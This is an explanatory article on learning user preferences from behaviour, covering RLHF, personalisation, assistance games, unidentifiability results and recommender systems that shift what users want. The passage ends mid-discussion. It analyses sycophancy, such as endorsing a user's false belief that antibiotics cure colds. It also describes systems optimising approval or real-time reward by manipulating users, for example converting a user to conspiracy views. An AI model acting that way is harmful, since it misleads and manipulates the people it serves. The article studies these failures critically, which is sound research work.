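# Learning a user's preferences from behaviour: value learning, personalised assistants and sycophancy

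## Preferences, approval and interests: the basic ideas

Value learning means having an AI system infer what people want or value from evidence, instead of writing the goal down in advance. The evidence can be choices, ratings, corrections, conversations or a stored history of earlier use. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT use value learning in two ways. Their makers train them on people's judgements of sample answers, and many assistants then adjust their replies to the individual user, which is called personalisation. Both are difficult because the system has access only to what people do and say, and people can approve of an answer that does them no good.

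The case for learning goals starts with how badly attempts to write them down have gone. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) discusses Bill Hibbard's 2001 proposal to train a recogniser to detect happiness from faces, voices and body language, then build a machine that acts to produce as much of it as possible. Soares objects that such a machine would score best by manufacturing vast numbers of animatronic figures that the recogniser would classify as happy. Hibbard later accepted the point. Forbidding the figures would not help much, because the machine would still be maximising the same quantity and would find another way to do so.

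Soares instead takes as his model the way computers learn to spot cats in a video. Nobody can write the rule, but a system can learn it from labelled examples. It can also learn the wrong rule, which he illustrates with an old parable of machine learning. A program learns to tell photographs of woods that hide a tank from photographs of empty woods, but fails on new pictures. The photographer had taken one set on a sunny day and the other on a cloudy day, and the program had learned to distinguish brightness. An assistant's training record can mislead in the same way. If every well-rated answer was both correct and agreeable, the record does not show which quality earned the rating.

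### Behaviour as evidence

Economists have long inferred what people want from what they choose, and they call the result revealed preference. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) gives three reasons for using this method in AI: machines can obtain data about behaviour, the data lets them respond as events unfold, and welfare economists have studied the method for decades. Inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that applies the method most directly, searches for a reward function (a rule that assigns each outcome a number for how good it is) that would explain a person's actions. The assistance game, in which a machine tries to serve a reward function that only the person knows, builds on the same idea.

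Since nobody chooses perfectly, these methods allow for slips. The usual assumption, as Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) explain in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, is that the probability of choosing an option *c* rises exponentially with its expected value to the person:

$$P(c) \propto \exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U(c)]\big)$$

Here *U* is the value of the outcome and *β* measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At *β* = 0 the choices are random, and when *β* is large the person almost always takes the best option.

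But people's mistakes are often systematic, and the formula treats them as noise. If someone buys whatever the shop puts at eye level, the model will infer that they love those products. Behaviour also fits too many explanations. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of a shopper who buys ten apples and then two oranges. Perhaps she likes apples better, but a function that assigns value only to that exact sequence of purchases fits the data just as well. And much of what people care about never shows in their actions, a gap that de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls the value generalization problem. Gabriel gives the example of choices in emergencies, which matter a great deal but which an observer rarely sees.

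### Four things in one thumbs-up

Suppose a user writes that she has started taking antibiotics left over from last winter because they always clear up her colds, and asks how many days to take them. The assistant tells her in two lines to take them for five days and praises her for acting early. She presses the thumbs-up button.

That press can reflect her taste for short answers. It can reflect her belief that antibiotics cure colds, which is false because viruses cause colds and antibiotics act on bacteria. It can reflect a momentary wish for approval, because she enjoyed hearing that she had done well. Or it can reflect her considered interest, meaning what she would want on reflection if she knew the facts, which is presumably to get better without needless side effects. Here her taste, belief and wish for approval all favour a thumbs-up and her considered interest would favour a thumbs-down,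 but the button records only one press.

The assistant should treat these four differently. She can hardly be wrong about liking short answers, so the assistant can reasonably give them to her. Her belief about antibiotics is good evidence of what she thinks, but not of whether they work on colds. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) makes the general point that what people click on may neither benefit them nor reflect their values.

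Gabriel considers several things a system could aim at instead of the button, in this order: a person's instructions, their expressed intentions, their revealed preferences, the preferences they would have if rational and informed, their interests, and moral values. Aiming at informed preferences would deal with the antibiotics case. But nobody can observe those preferences, so a designer has to apply some corrective filter to the preferences people do show, and it is unclear whose filter that should be. The problem is worse for interests, because an assistant that overrides its user for her own good can be wrong about what is good for her.

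Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a different standard. They argue that a preference is only a ranking of two options, which people construct from richer values such as health or honesty, and that a general-purpose assistant should follow the norms of being a good assistant rather than its user's preferences as such. This standard is vague, but it leads to a sensible result in the antibiotics example. A good human assistant would keep the reply to two lines and say in them that the pills will not help.

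Current practice relies mostly on preferences. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticises model developers for using preferences in place of values, mainly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

### From comparisons to a trained assistant

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes RLHF in three steps. It starts with a language model, a neural network that has learned to predict text by training on a huge number of web pages. Such a model only continues the text it is given. In Lambert's example, a model completes a sentence about the American president in 2006 with the right name, then adds stray facts about that year. Trainers therefore first show the model many examples of questions with good answers, until it learns to answer questions.

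Next, people compare answers to the same question and mark the one they prefer. Engineers use these comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that takes a question and an answer and outputs a number predicting how people would score the answer. Finally, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model's policy (its probabilities over possible answers) to make high-scoring answers more likely.

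OpenAI set the pattern with InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a team of 40 contractors and about 13,000 prompts for the first step, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for the last step. The labellers preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The paper states that the preferences used in training were mostly those of the labellers and the researchers, not "human values" in any broader sense. Companies have since added other stages, including reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In Lambert's account, RLHF is still the stage that shapes style and preferences that are hard to quantify.

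To turn comparisons into scores, the reward model needs an assumption about how the two relate. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model. If *r(y)* is the reward of answer *y*, the probability that a person prefers *y* to another answer *y′* is

$$P(y \text{ preferred to } y') = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-(r(y)-r(y'))\big)}$$

If the reward model gives one answer a score of 2 and the other a score of 1, the formula predicts that people will choose the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time. It predicts an even split when the scores are equal and about 95% when they differ by 3. Only the difference matters, so scores of 12 and 11 also give 73%. For two options, this is the earlier formula for noisy choice with *β* set to 1. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the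 model gave to the labeller's actual choice. In this example, the penalty is 0.31 if she picked the higher-scoring answer and 1.31 if she picked the other.

Suppose that 70 in 100 labellers prefer a short answer to a long one. The best-fitting difference in reward is about 0.85, and training on that reward pushes the model towards short answers for everybody, including the 30 who wanted the long one. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) objects to this, using the example of users who like a formal, casual or technical style and a shared reward model that loses these differences. The reward also doesn't record why labellers preferred an answer, and personalisation does not fix this. If 70 in 100 prefer an answer because they share a false belief, the difference in reward is still about 0.85.

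### Where the individual user comes in

An assistant can adapt to one person through changes to the model's input text, the reward model, or the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. *A Survey of Personalized Large Language Models* (2025) sorts the field this way, and *FleetPilot* (2026) gives the formulas.

The simplest way to personalise a model is to change the text it reads. The system retrieves or summarises what it has stored about the user and adds this to the request. A short stored summary is called a user profile. With a personal reward model, the system can generate several candidate answers and send the one that scores highest for this user. Changing the weights means adding a user-specific correction to the model, usually a small add-on module. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (2025) puts the size of such modules at under 1% of the model's parameters,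 whereas a full copy of the model for every user would cost far too much. Profiles need no training, but they reduce a long history to a few lines and affect the surface features of an answer more easily than the reasoning behind it.

What a system adapts matters more here than where the adaptation happens. *Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) separates the personalisation of style (length, formality, how technical the answer is), of values or ideology, and of knowledge about the user. A tutor that remembers what a pupil already understands is clearly useful. Kirk and colleagues also warn that a system that adapts to a user's prior views may confirm her biases.

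### Sycophancy and over-personalisation

Sycophancy is agreeing with, praising or deferring to a user when the situation calls for correction, qualification or resistance. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, study it as inappropriate agreement. They point out that a model ought to agree with a valid claim and respect a genuine preference, so they label the user's claim before judging a reply, for instance as valid, unsupported, contested, or a matter of faith or values. A reply that leaves out the relevant objection can also be sycophantic, even if it doesn't openly endorse the claim.

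In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) distinguish agreement sycophancy, which is giving overly affirmative or flattering answers, from perspective sycophancy, which is framing information to match the user's viewpoint. An assistant that summarises a news story in conservative terms for a conservative reader may be showing perspective sycophancy without endorsing anything. They note that how much mirroring is excessive depends on a normative judgement. They take a third term, social sycophancy, from earlier work by Cheng and colleagues. It means excessively affirming a user's actions or self-image, typically in personal advice, and it can occur in the same reply as the other two.

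Over-personalisation means using information about the user when it is irrelevant or intrusive, or when it distorts the answer. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), a model explains gross domestic product to a retired police officer by comparing it to crime statistics. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) gives a nastier example, in which a hotel recommendation mentions the guest's past interest in facial surgery. A model can also give a real preference too much weight. *PersEvalBench* (2026) describes a user with severe social anxiety who must have private one-to-one appointments and once added that she would like a female practitioner "if possible". She urgently needs a dermatologist, and a model would be wrong to filter mainly by the practitioner's sex.

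*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) counts sycophancy as one type of over-personalisation, alongside irrelevance and repetition. But sycophancy and over-personalisation only partly overlap. A model can flatter a user it knows nothing about, and it can over-personalise without flattering, as in the police officer's economics lesson.

### One user, three requests

Suppose that, in the antibiotics example, the assistant has learned from the user's ratings only that it should be brief, be warm and take her side.

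She asks for a note turning down a colleague's dinner invitation. The lesson works well for her here because the note is hers and she is the authority on how it should sound.

A month later she asks the assistant to confirm that antibiotics will shorten her son's cold. The assistant can still be brief and warm, but taking her side would now be inappropriate agreement, and it could harm her son. Her history is still useful, because an assistant that knows what she believes can use its two lines to explain the difference between viruses and bacteria, which another user might not need.

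Then she describes a quarrel. She had promised to help a friend move house but cancelled that morning, and the friend has stopped answering her messages. The assistant cannot look up whether the friend is overreacting, and it has heard only one side. It can accept her word that the silence hurts without saying that she did nothing wrong. A reply that simply takes her side would probably get a thumbs-up, but it might lead her to lose the friend. It is also possible that the friendship has been bad for years and she would be glad to be out of it. Her past ratings do not show whether she wants to keep the friend, so the assistant would have to ask.

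## An assistant that does not know what its user wants

An assistant will ask its user what they want only if it is designed to benefit from the answer. A program that maximises a fixed score does not benefit, because no answer can change how it is scored. In an assistance game, the machine's score depends on what the person wants, which the machine does not know at the start. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) developed this idea to fix two flaws in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.

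### From watching to helping

A program that uses ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person it watches is doing the best she can for her goals, and infers her reward function from her behaviour. A robot assistant should then help her get what she wants. If it took the simplest next step and adopted her reward function as its own, a robot that watched her make coffee every morning would try to get coffee for itself.

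The other flaw is that behaving efficiently is a poor way to teach. Someone who makes her coffee quickly while a robot watches will not show it where she keeps the spare supplies or explain what to do about a pot left on the hotplate. Because the robot only observes, it cannot ask what the button with the steam symbol does.

The assistance game turns the watcher into a player. It consists of a set of world states, a set of actions for the person and another for the robot, and the probabilities with which their actions change the world. What the person wants is summed up in a parameter *θ*. At the start, chance draws *θ* from a distribution that both players know, but only the person sees the result. In every round, both observe the state, act and see what the other did. Both then earn the same reward, *R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; *θ*), which depends on the state, the two actions and *θ*. Each player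 tries to maximise the expected total

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\Big]$$

where *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

The designer gives the robot the same reward as the person because this leads them to teach and learn without a separate rule. Not knowing *θ* may reduce the robot's reward, so it has a reason to learn about it. The person does better when the robot understands her, so she has a reason to teach it. Economists study a harder problem between employers and employees, since an employee has desires of his own. In the assistance game, the robot and the person can only work towards different ends because the robot does not fully know *θ*.

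### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a person and a robot who make office supplies. A number *θ* between 0 and 1 measures how much the person values paperclips compared with staples, so a batch of *p* paperclips and *q* staples is worth *θp* + (1 − *θ*)*q*. She goes first and makes two staples, one of each, or two paperclips. The robot then makes 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips, and the game ends.

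At first, the robot considers every value of *θ* equally likely. Suppose it knows that she makes two staples when *θ* is below 1/3, one of each when it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and two paperclips otherwise. If it sees two staples, it concludes that *θ* is between 0 and 1/3. Because it will get no more evidence and the reward is linear in *θ*, it does best by acting as if *θ* were 1/6, the average of that range. At that value, 90 staples are worth 75, 50 of each are worth 50, and 90 paperclips are worth 15, so the robot makes 90 staples.

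Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes instead that she simply takes the best option for herself on her own turn. She would then make one of each only if *θ* were exactly 0.5. But suppose *θ* is 0.49, so that she likes staples very slightly better, and the robot reads her actions under this assumption:

| She makes | Worth to her | The robot then makes | Worth to her | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
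| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.0 | 51.00 |

She would gain 4.1 on the robot's turn by giving up 0.02 on her own, so a sensible person will not behave as the robot assumes, and a robot built for the game should account for that. In the best pair of strategies, she makes one of each whenever *θ* lies between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. These bounds come from comparing totals. Two staples followed by 90 more are worth 92(1 − *θ*), and one of each followed by 50 more of each is worth 51, so the two plans are equal at *θ* = 41/92.

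*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reports the same thing in a cooking game solved by computer. The person wants either a sandwich or tomato soup and cannot tell the robot which. If she wants soup, she starts with the tomatoes, because only the soup uses them. If she wants the sandwich, she does nothing for a turn. This would waste a turn if she were cooking alone, but here the robot can infer that she wants the sandwich, since she would have taken tomatoes for soup. Taking bread or meat would be less clear because either could be for both recipes. The pair always made the right dish, whereas a robot using ordinary inverse reinforcement learning failed up to half the time.

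### Why it has no reason to flatter

In a chat, *θ* could describe how much the user values accuracy and how much she values agreement. A thumbs-up is then one of her actions, and the assistant treats it as evidence about *θ* rather than as a reward. If an accurate answer is worth 1 to her and a flattering falsehood 0, the assistant receives a reward of 0 for the falsehood even when she approves of it. An assistant trained to maximise predicted approval would treat the same thumbs-up as success.

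Flattery also does not help the assistant learn what the user wants. If it knows that she will press the button for any pleasant answer, it learns nothing when she presses it. It might learn something by asking her a question or giving an answer she could disagree with.

This holds only for a user who wants accuracy. If *θ* puts all the weight on agreement, the assistant will agree with her, because the game's reward is based on what she wants and does not separately count what is good for her. The argument also depends on the assistant interpreting her actions correctly. It never sees *θ*, so it must infer *θ* from her actions, using a model of how a person with each possible goal would behave. If that model is right, a few odd choices can still mislead the assistant, but it has no systematic bias towards flattery.

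### Six flattering answers out of ten

A hypothetical example shows what happens when the model is wrong. A user is planning to open a café and wants accurate advice. Ten times, the assistant shows him an accurate answer and a flattering answer to a question about his plan. He picks the flattering answer six times because it sounds right to him and he thinks it is the accurate one.

The assistant considers two possibilities, that he wants accuracy or that he wants agreement, and starts with even odds. It assumes that people who want accuracy pick the flattering answer 20% of the time, by mistake, and that people who want agreement pick it 80% of the time. To update its belief, it compares how probable his ten choices are in each case:

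$$\frac{P(\text{choices}\mid\text{wants agreement})}{P(\text{choices}\mid\text{wants accuracy})}=\frac{0.8^6\times 0.2^4}{0.2^6\times 0.8^4}=16$$

At odds of 16 to 1, the assistant is 94% sure that its user wants agreement, so it flatters him. Its arithmetic is correct, and it is trying to give him what he wants.

Now suppose the assistant had known that people like him, who want accuracy, choose the flattering answer 60% of the time. The denominator becomes 0.6⁶ × 0.4⁴, the ratio falls to about 0.35, and the assistant is only 26% sure that he wants agreement, so it gives him accurate answers. His choices are the same in both cases, and only the assumed error rate has changed. Once that rate passes about 37%, the assistant switches from thinking he more likely wants agreement to thinking he more likely wants accuracy.

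More data makes the problem worse. If he keeps choosing at the same rate and picks the flattering answer 60 times out of 100, the assistant that assumes the wrong error rate puts the odds that he wants agreement at about a trillion to one.

Letting the assistant learn the error rate along with the goal does not solve the problem, because two explanations fit the user's choices equally well. He may want accuracy but be fooled by flattery 60% of the time, or he may want agreement but mistakenly choose the accurate answer 40% of the time. Under either explanation, he picks the flattering answer six times in ten. If the assistant starts out treating the two as equally likely, it will still do so after a million more choices of this kind.

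The usual formula for noisy choice assumes that a person is at least as likely to pick the better option as the worse one. This hides the difficulty by ruling out one of the explanations, that the user picks the worse option most of the time. A reward model fitted to this user's choices with the Bradley–Terry formula would score the flattering answer about 0.41 higher.

Teaching does not solve the café owner's problem. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, simulated a cook who makes random slips and a robot that knows how often she slips and expects her to teach. With four recipes and a fairly reliable cook, the pair made the right dish 97% of the time, against 46% under ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. With a very erratic cook, the figures were 29% and 24%. Malik and colleagues also tested robots with a wrong estimate of the cook's reliability.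 Averaged over right and wrong estimates, the pair still succeeded more than 90% of the time if the cook was teaching. If she was not, they succeeded about 70% of the time with a rational cook and 40% with an erratic one. All these cooks know which dish they want and which ingredients belong in it, whereas the café owner cannot teach by choosing accurate answers because he cannot tell which ones are accurate.

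### Any goal fits any behaviour

The café owner's case is an example of a general result. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models a person as a reward function *R* and a planner *p*. The planner turns her goals into behaviour and includes all her biases and mistakes, so her behaviour is *p*(*R*). An observer sees the behaviour and wants to recover *R*.

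Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) prove that every reward function is compatible with every pattern of behaviour. The proof is one line long. For any reward function *R*, there is a planner that ignores *R* and produces exactly the behaviour observed. Even an observer who knew what the person would do in every possible situation could not rule out any goal.

Researchers already knew that behaviour underdetermines reward. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) considers people who act optimally, and even then an observer cannot determine their exact reward function from their behaviour. Some of that ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward changes no decision, and the observer can remove the rest by watching the person in enough different environments. But if the person is fallible, new environments need not help, because a suitable planner can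 make whatever she does there consistent with the wrong reward function. Whatever the machine then does, its loss would be at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function that fits the evidence.

When many explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and they find absurd explanations among the shortest. One absurd explanation of the café owner's behaviour is that he wants nothing and just makes the choices he makes. Another is that his only goal is to make exactly those choices, and he achieves it perfectly. A third is that he wants to avoid exactly those choices and fails every time. Each adds only a few lines to a program that reproduces his behaviour.

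They also show that for any sensible explanation of a person's behaviour, there is another of about the same length, with the goals reversed and the planner reversed to match. Someone who pursues her goals fairly well behaves exactly like someone who has the opposite goals and pursues them terribly.

The weaker part of the argument is the claim that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones, which Armstrong and Mindermann label a conjecture. They point out that a sensible explanation would need a lot of detail, for example on why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. But a long explanation can still be the shortest way to generate something as complicated as human behaviour. If the sensible explanation is the shortest, a preference for simplicity might find it. The reversed twin is harder to dismiss, because it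 differs from the original by little more than two minus signs. A rule that always took the shorter program would have to decide what a person wants from that small difference in length, which can depend on the programming language.

### What can separate a goal from a mistake

Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that the task is hopeless. People constantly judge each other's goals and mistakes, and often agree, so they must share assumptions that do not come from observation alone. A machine would need some of these built in. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a similar point in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015). A perfect model of a person's behaviour only lets a machine imitate her. To do better than her, it needs to know which parts of her behaviour are mistakes, so he considers modelling those mistakes the main part of the problem. He accepts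 that simple models of error work in narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that they would work for running a company.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, tested how far a few assumptions would go. They simulated people moving around a grid with good and bad squares. Some were short-sighted, some overconfident, some gave in to nearby temptations, and half of them also made random slips. A program inferred the rewards from their movements and then planned its own route. It earned the following shares of the best possible reward, on average:

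| What the program assumed | Share of the best reward |
|---|---|
| People act perfectly | 67% |
| People act well, with random slips | 80% |
| Unknown biases, but people are close to rational | 86% |
| Unknown biases, with people's goals given for some tasks | 90% |
| Unknown biases and neither kind of help | 3% |

As the theorem implies, the program in the last row learned almost nothing useful, because it had nothing to anchor it. Learning the biases brought modest gains, but it required a neural network that planned only approximately, which reduced performance. For an unbiased person, an exact planner earned 98%, compared with about 87% for the learned planners.

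The two helpful assumptions would have opposite effects on the café owner. If the assistant assumes that he is close to rational, it will conclude that he wants flattery, because he chooses it more than half the time. The assistant would do better to watch him on a task where his goal is known. In a quiz with a prize for correct answers, he presumably wants to be right, so if he picks the pleasant answer six times in ten, the assistant has measured his error rate. It must then assume that he makes mistakes about his café in the same way as in the quiz. Shah and colleagues call their version of this assumption strong, because people may have different biases in different tasks.

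Another way is to change what the person knows. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a very strong hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat, but Bob has been betting very confidently. She calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may be in love with him, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his manner that he will. Calling serves either goal, even though the two are exact opposites in this situation. Seeing how she plays when she knows Bob's cards would help to show which goal she has.

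The assistant could do the equivalent by showing the café owner which answers contain errors, and why. If he then switches to the accurate ones, the assistant has good evidence that his earlier choices were mistakes. This inference also assumes that people show their real goals when they are better informed, but most people would accept that.

The assistant could also ask him what he wants. That would probably help, though his reply is more behaviour to interpret. Most people say they want the truth, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of the questions changes how people describe their values. Skalse and Abate (2024) consider it practically impossible for a simple model to capture fully how preferences lead to behaviour. Their paper, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, provides mathematical tools for working out how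 much ambiguity a given model leaves and how well the inference survives when the model is wrong.

### What a learning assistant can provably achieve

Even with a correct model, the person and the assistant have to find good strategies, and they usually cannot agree on them beforehand. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient algorithms that provably learn to play such games well. In the paper's version, the game repeats for *T* rounds. In each round the person has a preference, which may differ from the last one, and takes an action. The assistant sees the action and responds. Both then receive a reward between 0 and 1, which the assistant sees.

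Ananthakrishnan and colleagues compare the total with what the best fixed pair of strategies, chosen with hindsight, would have earned. They prove that the players can reach 1 − 1/*e* (about 63%) of that amount, minus a shortfall that grows no faster than *T*^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors. The shortfall per round therefore shrinks towards zero, and halving the bound on it takes about sixteen times as many rounds. If the players agree in advance on a code that lets her announce a change of strategy through her actions, the shortfall grows only with the square root of *T*, and halving the per-round bound takes about four times as many rounds.

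No efficient algorithm can guarantee a share larger than 63% unless a widely believed conjecture about computation is false. The person may have many possible wants but only a few signals, so the players must choose a few responses that together cover as many of those wants as they can. Computer scientists have long known that it is hard to beat 63% on this kind of covering problem.

These theorems do not solve the café owner's problem, because they assume that the person follows a prescribed algorithm and that the assistant sees how well each round really went for that person. A chat assistant sees thumbs-ups instead. If an engineer used those as the reward, the guarantee would apply to thumbs-ups, and flattery would earn the assistant more reward than accuracy whenever the user approved of it more often.

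The guarantees also require the whole sequence of preferences to be settled before the first round. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show why with a game that has three possible preferences and two signals. An opponent who picks each new preference after seeing the earlier rounds can make the players average at least a sixth of a point less per round than the best strategies in hindsight, however long they play. A real user's preferences are not settled in advance either, since the assistant's answers can change them.

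## When the assistant can change what the user wants

An assistant whose answers change what its user wants has to choose between serving the preferences she had when she started, the ones she has today and the ones she will have after a year of its advice. Even perfectly accurate inference of her preferences at every moment would not settle that choice.

The worry first arose with recommender systems, the programs that choose which video or post a person sees next. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) argues that a system trained to earn clicks over a long period has an incentive to shift its users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. Suppose a video site's system accurately predicts the clicks of people who watch a single genre, but often guesses wrong for people with mixed tastes. Narrowing those people's tastes would bring more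 clicks later, and the system could learn to do this without anyone intending it. The paper proposes that designers estimate such shifts before release, using a model of preference change fitted to past data. It tests the method only on simulated users, and researchers have not settled how often real recommenders learn harmful strategies of this kind.

### A reward function that moves

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, treat the problem for AI systems in general. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model of planning in reinforcement learning, which has one fixed reward function. Their dynamic-reward version replaces the fixed function with a family of them:

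$$M=\langle S,\ \Theta,\ A,\ T,\ R_\theta\rangle$$

*S* is the set of world states and *A* is the set of actions. Θ is the set of cognitive states the person can be in. Each state *θ* includes anything that affects how she evaluates events, such as her preferences, beliefs and mood, and *R*θ gives the scores she would assign in that state. The transition rule *T* specifies how likely each action is to change the world and the person. Here the machine knows *θ* and can alter it, whereas in the assistance game *θ* is hidden from the machine and never changes.

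Since the same event can earn different scores from the same person at different times, "the highest total reward" means nothing until someone decides whose scores to add up. Sometimes the decision makes no difference, because one policy is best by the standards of every state the person could reach. If there is no such policy, Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous. In symbols, no single policy *π* maximises

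$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big]$$

for every *θ* in Θ, where *H* is the horizon, the number of steps over which the system plans.

One way to measure a system's influence on a person's reward function is to compare it against a baseline in which the system does nothing. Under this definition, an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy for it makes the person's reward function develop differently than it would have in that baseline.

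### Bob and the conspiracy content

At each step, a system either shows a man called Bob conspiracy content or does nothing. The content makes him a conspiracy theorist from the next step on, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. He scores the system's actions as follows:

| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracies |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in his natural state | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

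Over ten steps, natural Bob would score constant exposure at −1,000 and being left alone at +100. The conspiracy theorist would score constant exposure at +1,000 and being left alone at −1,000. No policy is best by both sets of scores, so the problem is normatively ambiguous.

Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning usually count a user's reactions as they happen. Carroll and colleagues call this objective real-time reward, because the user scores each step with the preferences he has at that step. Leaving Bob alone for *H* steps earns 10*H*. If the system shows him conspiracies at every step, he scores the first at −100, as his natural self, and each later one at +100, as a conspiracy theorist. The total is −100 + 100(*H* − 1), or 100*H* − 200.

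| Steps | Leave Bob alone | Show conspiracies throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

Over three or more steps, the system does best by changing what he wants, because his initial dislike counts only once and he is easier to satisfy afterwards.

The payoffs are invented, but the effect is more general. Carroll and colleagues prove a version of it for a simple setting in which outcomes are not random and a person who has changed cannot change back. If the average reward available after the change is higher than the best average without it, influencing the person is optimal under real-time reward over a long enough horizon.

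Concluding that Bob is better off requires his two sets of scores to be on a common scale, and the ratings don't guarantee that they are. In another of the paper's examples, a person gives 5 points to being left alone and 0 to being influenced. Influencing her puts her in a state where she gives everything 20 points more, so the scores become 25 and 20. She would rather be left alone in both states. Leaving her alone for all ten steps earns 50 points, but influencing her for the first nine and stopping at the last earns 185, so a system that maximises real-time reward influences her despite her preference.

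Bob could not reliably protect himself by giving the first exposure a worse score. Over ten steps, he would need to put it below −800, and the conspiracy theorist could then raise his own scores in reply, with the two outdoing each other for ever.

A shorter horizon protects Bob, since conversion yields no net gain within two steps, but it makes other problems worse. A misleading headline gets a click immediately and reduces trust later, so a system that looks only one step ahead will choose it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. A system's effective horizon can also be longer than it appears. In 2016, YouTube's recommender picked one video at a time, but it based each choice on a prediction of how long the whole viewing session would last. Carroll and colleagues show that, under idealised conditions, repeatedly retraining such a system on its own results leads it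 to the same policy as long-term planning.

### Holding the user to his first preferences

Another way to protect Bob is to ignore what he comes to want later. Engineers could measure a user's preferences once, before the system can affect them, and use those scores throughout. Under this initial-reward objective, the system would leave natural Bob alone.

Carroll and colleagues illustrate the drawback with a therapy chatbot. Its makers learn a personal reward model from the current preferences of a user called Charlie, then train the chatbot on long simulated conversations in which that model scores every turn. If Charlie currently endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot will probably encourage them, even if he would have come to question them later.

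Suppose Charlie is convinced his colleagues despise him. He gives the assistant 1 point for agreeing and 0 for asking how he knows. Over twenty sessions, constant agreement earns 20 points. Perhaps five sessions of questions would have taught him to value being questioned, but the reward model would still give each of those sessions 0, because it represents only the preferences he had when he signed up.

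This is preference lock-in, and it can restore a preference as well as encourage it. If the engineers had measured Bob's preferences while he was a conspiracy theorist, the system would show him conspiracies at every step. If he then lost interest by chance, it would ignore his new wishes and draw him back in. Measuring his preferences again every few months might not free him, because he would still want conspiracy content each time.

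The initial-reward objective can also lead an assistant to change the user's preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek has one great ambition, to be a poet, although being one would not make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition will push him to become a poet. He then finds that he hates it and scores every step at −10, but the assistant keeps pushing because it counts only his original ambition.

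### Whose scores should count?

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and add a further case to test them. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She does not want nudges while she is tired, but once she has energy she wants them, even for times when she will be tired again. The table shows what each objective recommends when Bob starts in his natural state, Derek starts out ambitious and Diana starts out tired.

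| Objective | Whose scores count | Convert Bob? | Push Derek? | Nudge Diana? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Yes | No | Yes |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | No | Yes | No |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the system | No | Yes | No |
| Myopic reward | The person now, one step ahead | No | Yes | No |
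| Privileged reward | A version that the designer picks | Depends | Depends | Depends |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, if the system does not alter how they develop | No | No | No |
| ParetoUD | Every version, each with a veto | No | No | No |

Judging by final reward makes some sense because people often judge better in hindsight, but it also lets the system raise its score by changing the preferences used to judge it. Even over a single step, converting Bob earns 100 under his new preferences, while leaving him alone earns 10. Carroll and colleagues consider the usual form of RLHF similar to this objective, since raters score an answer after it has affected them.

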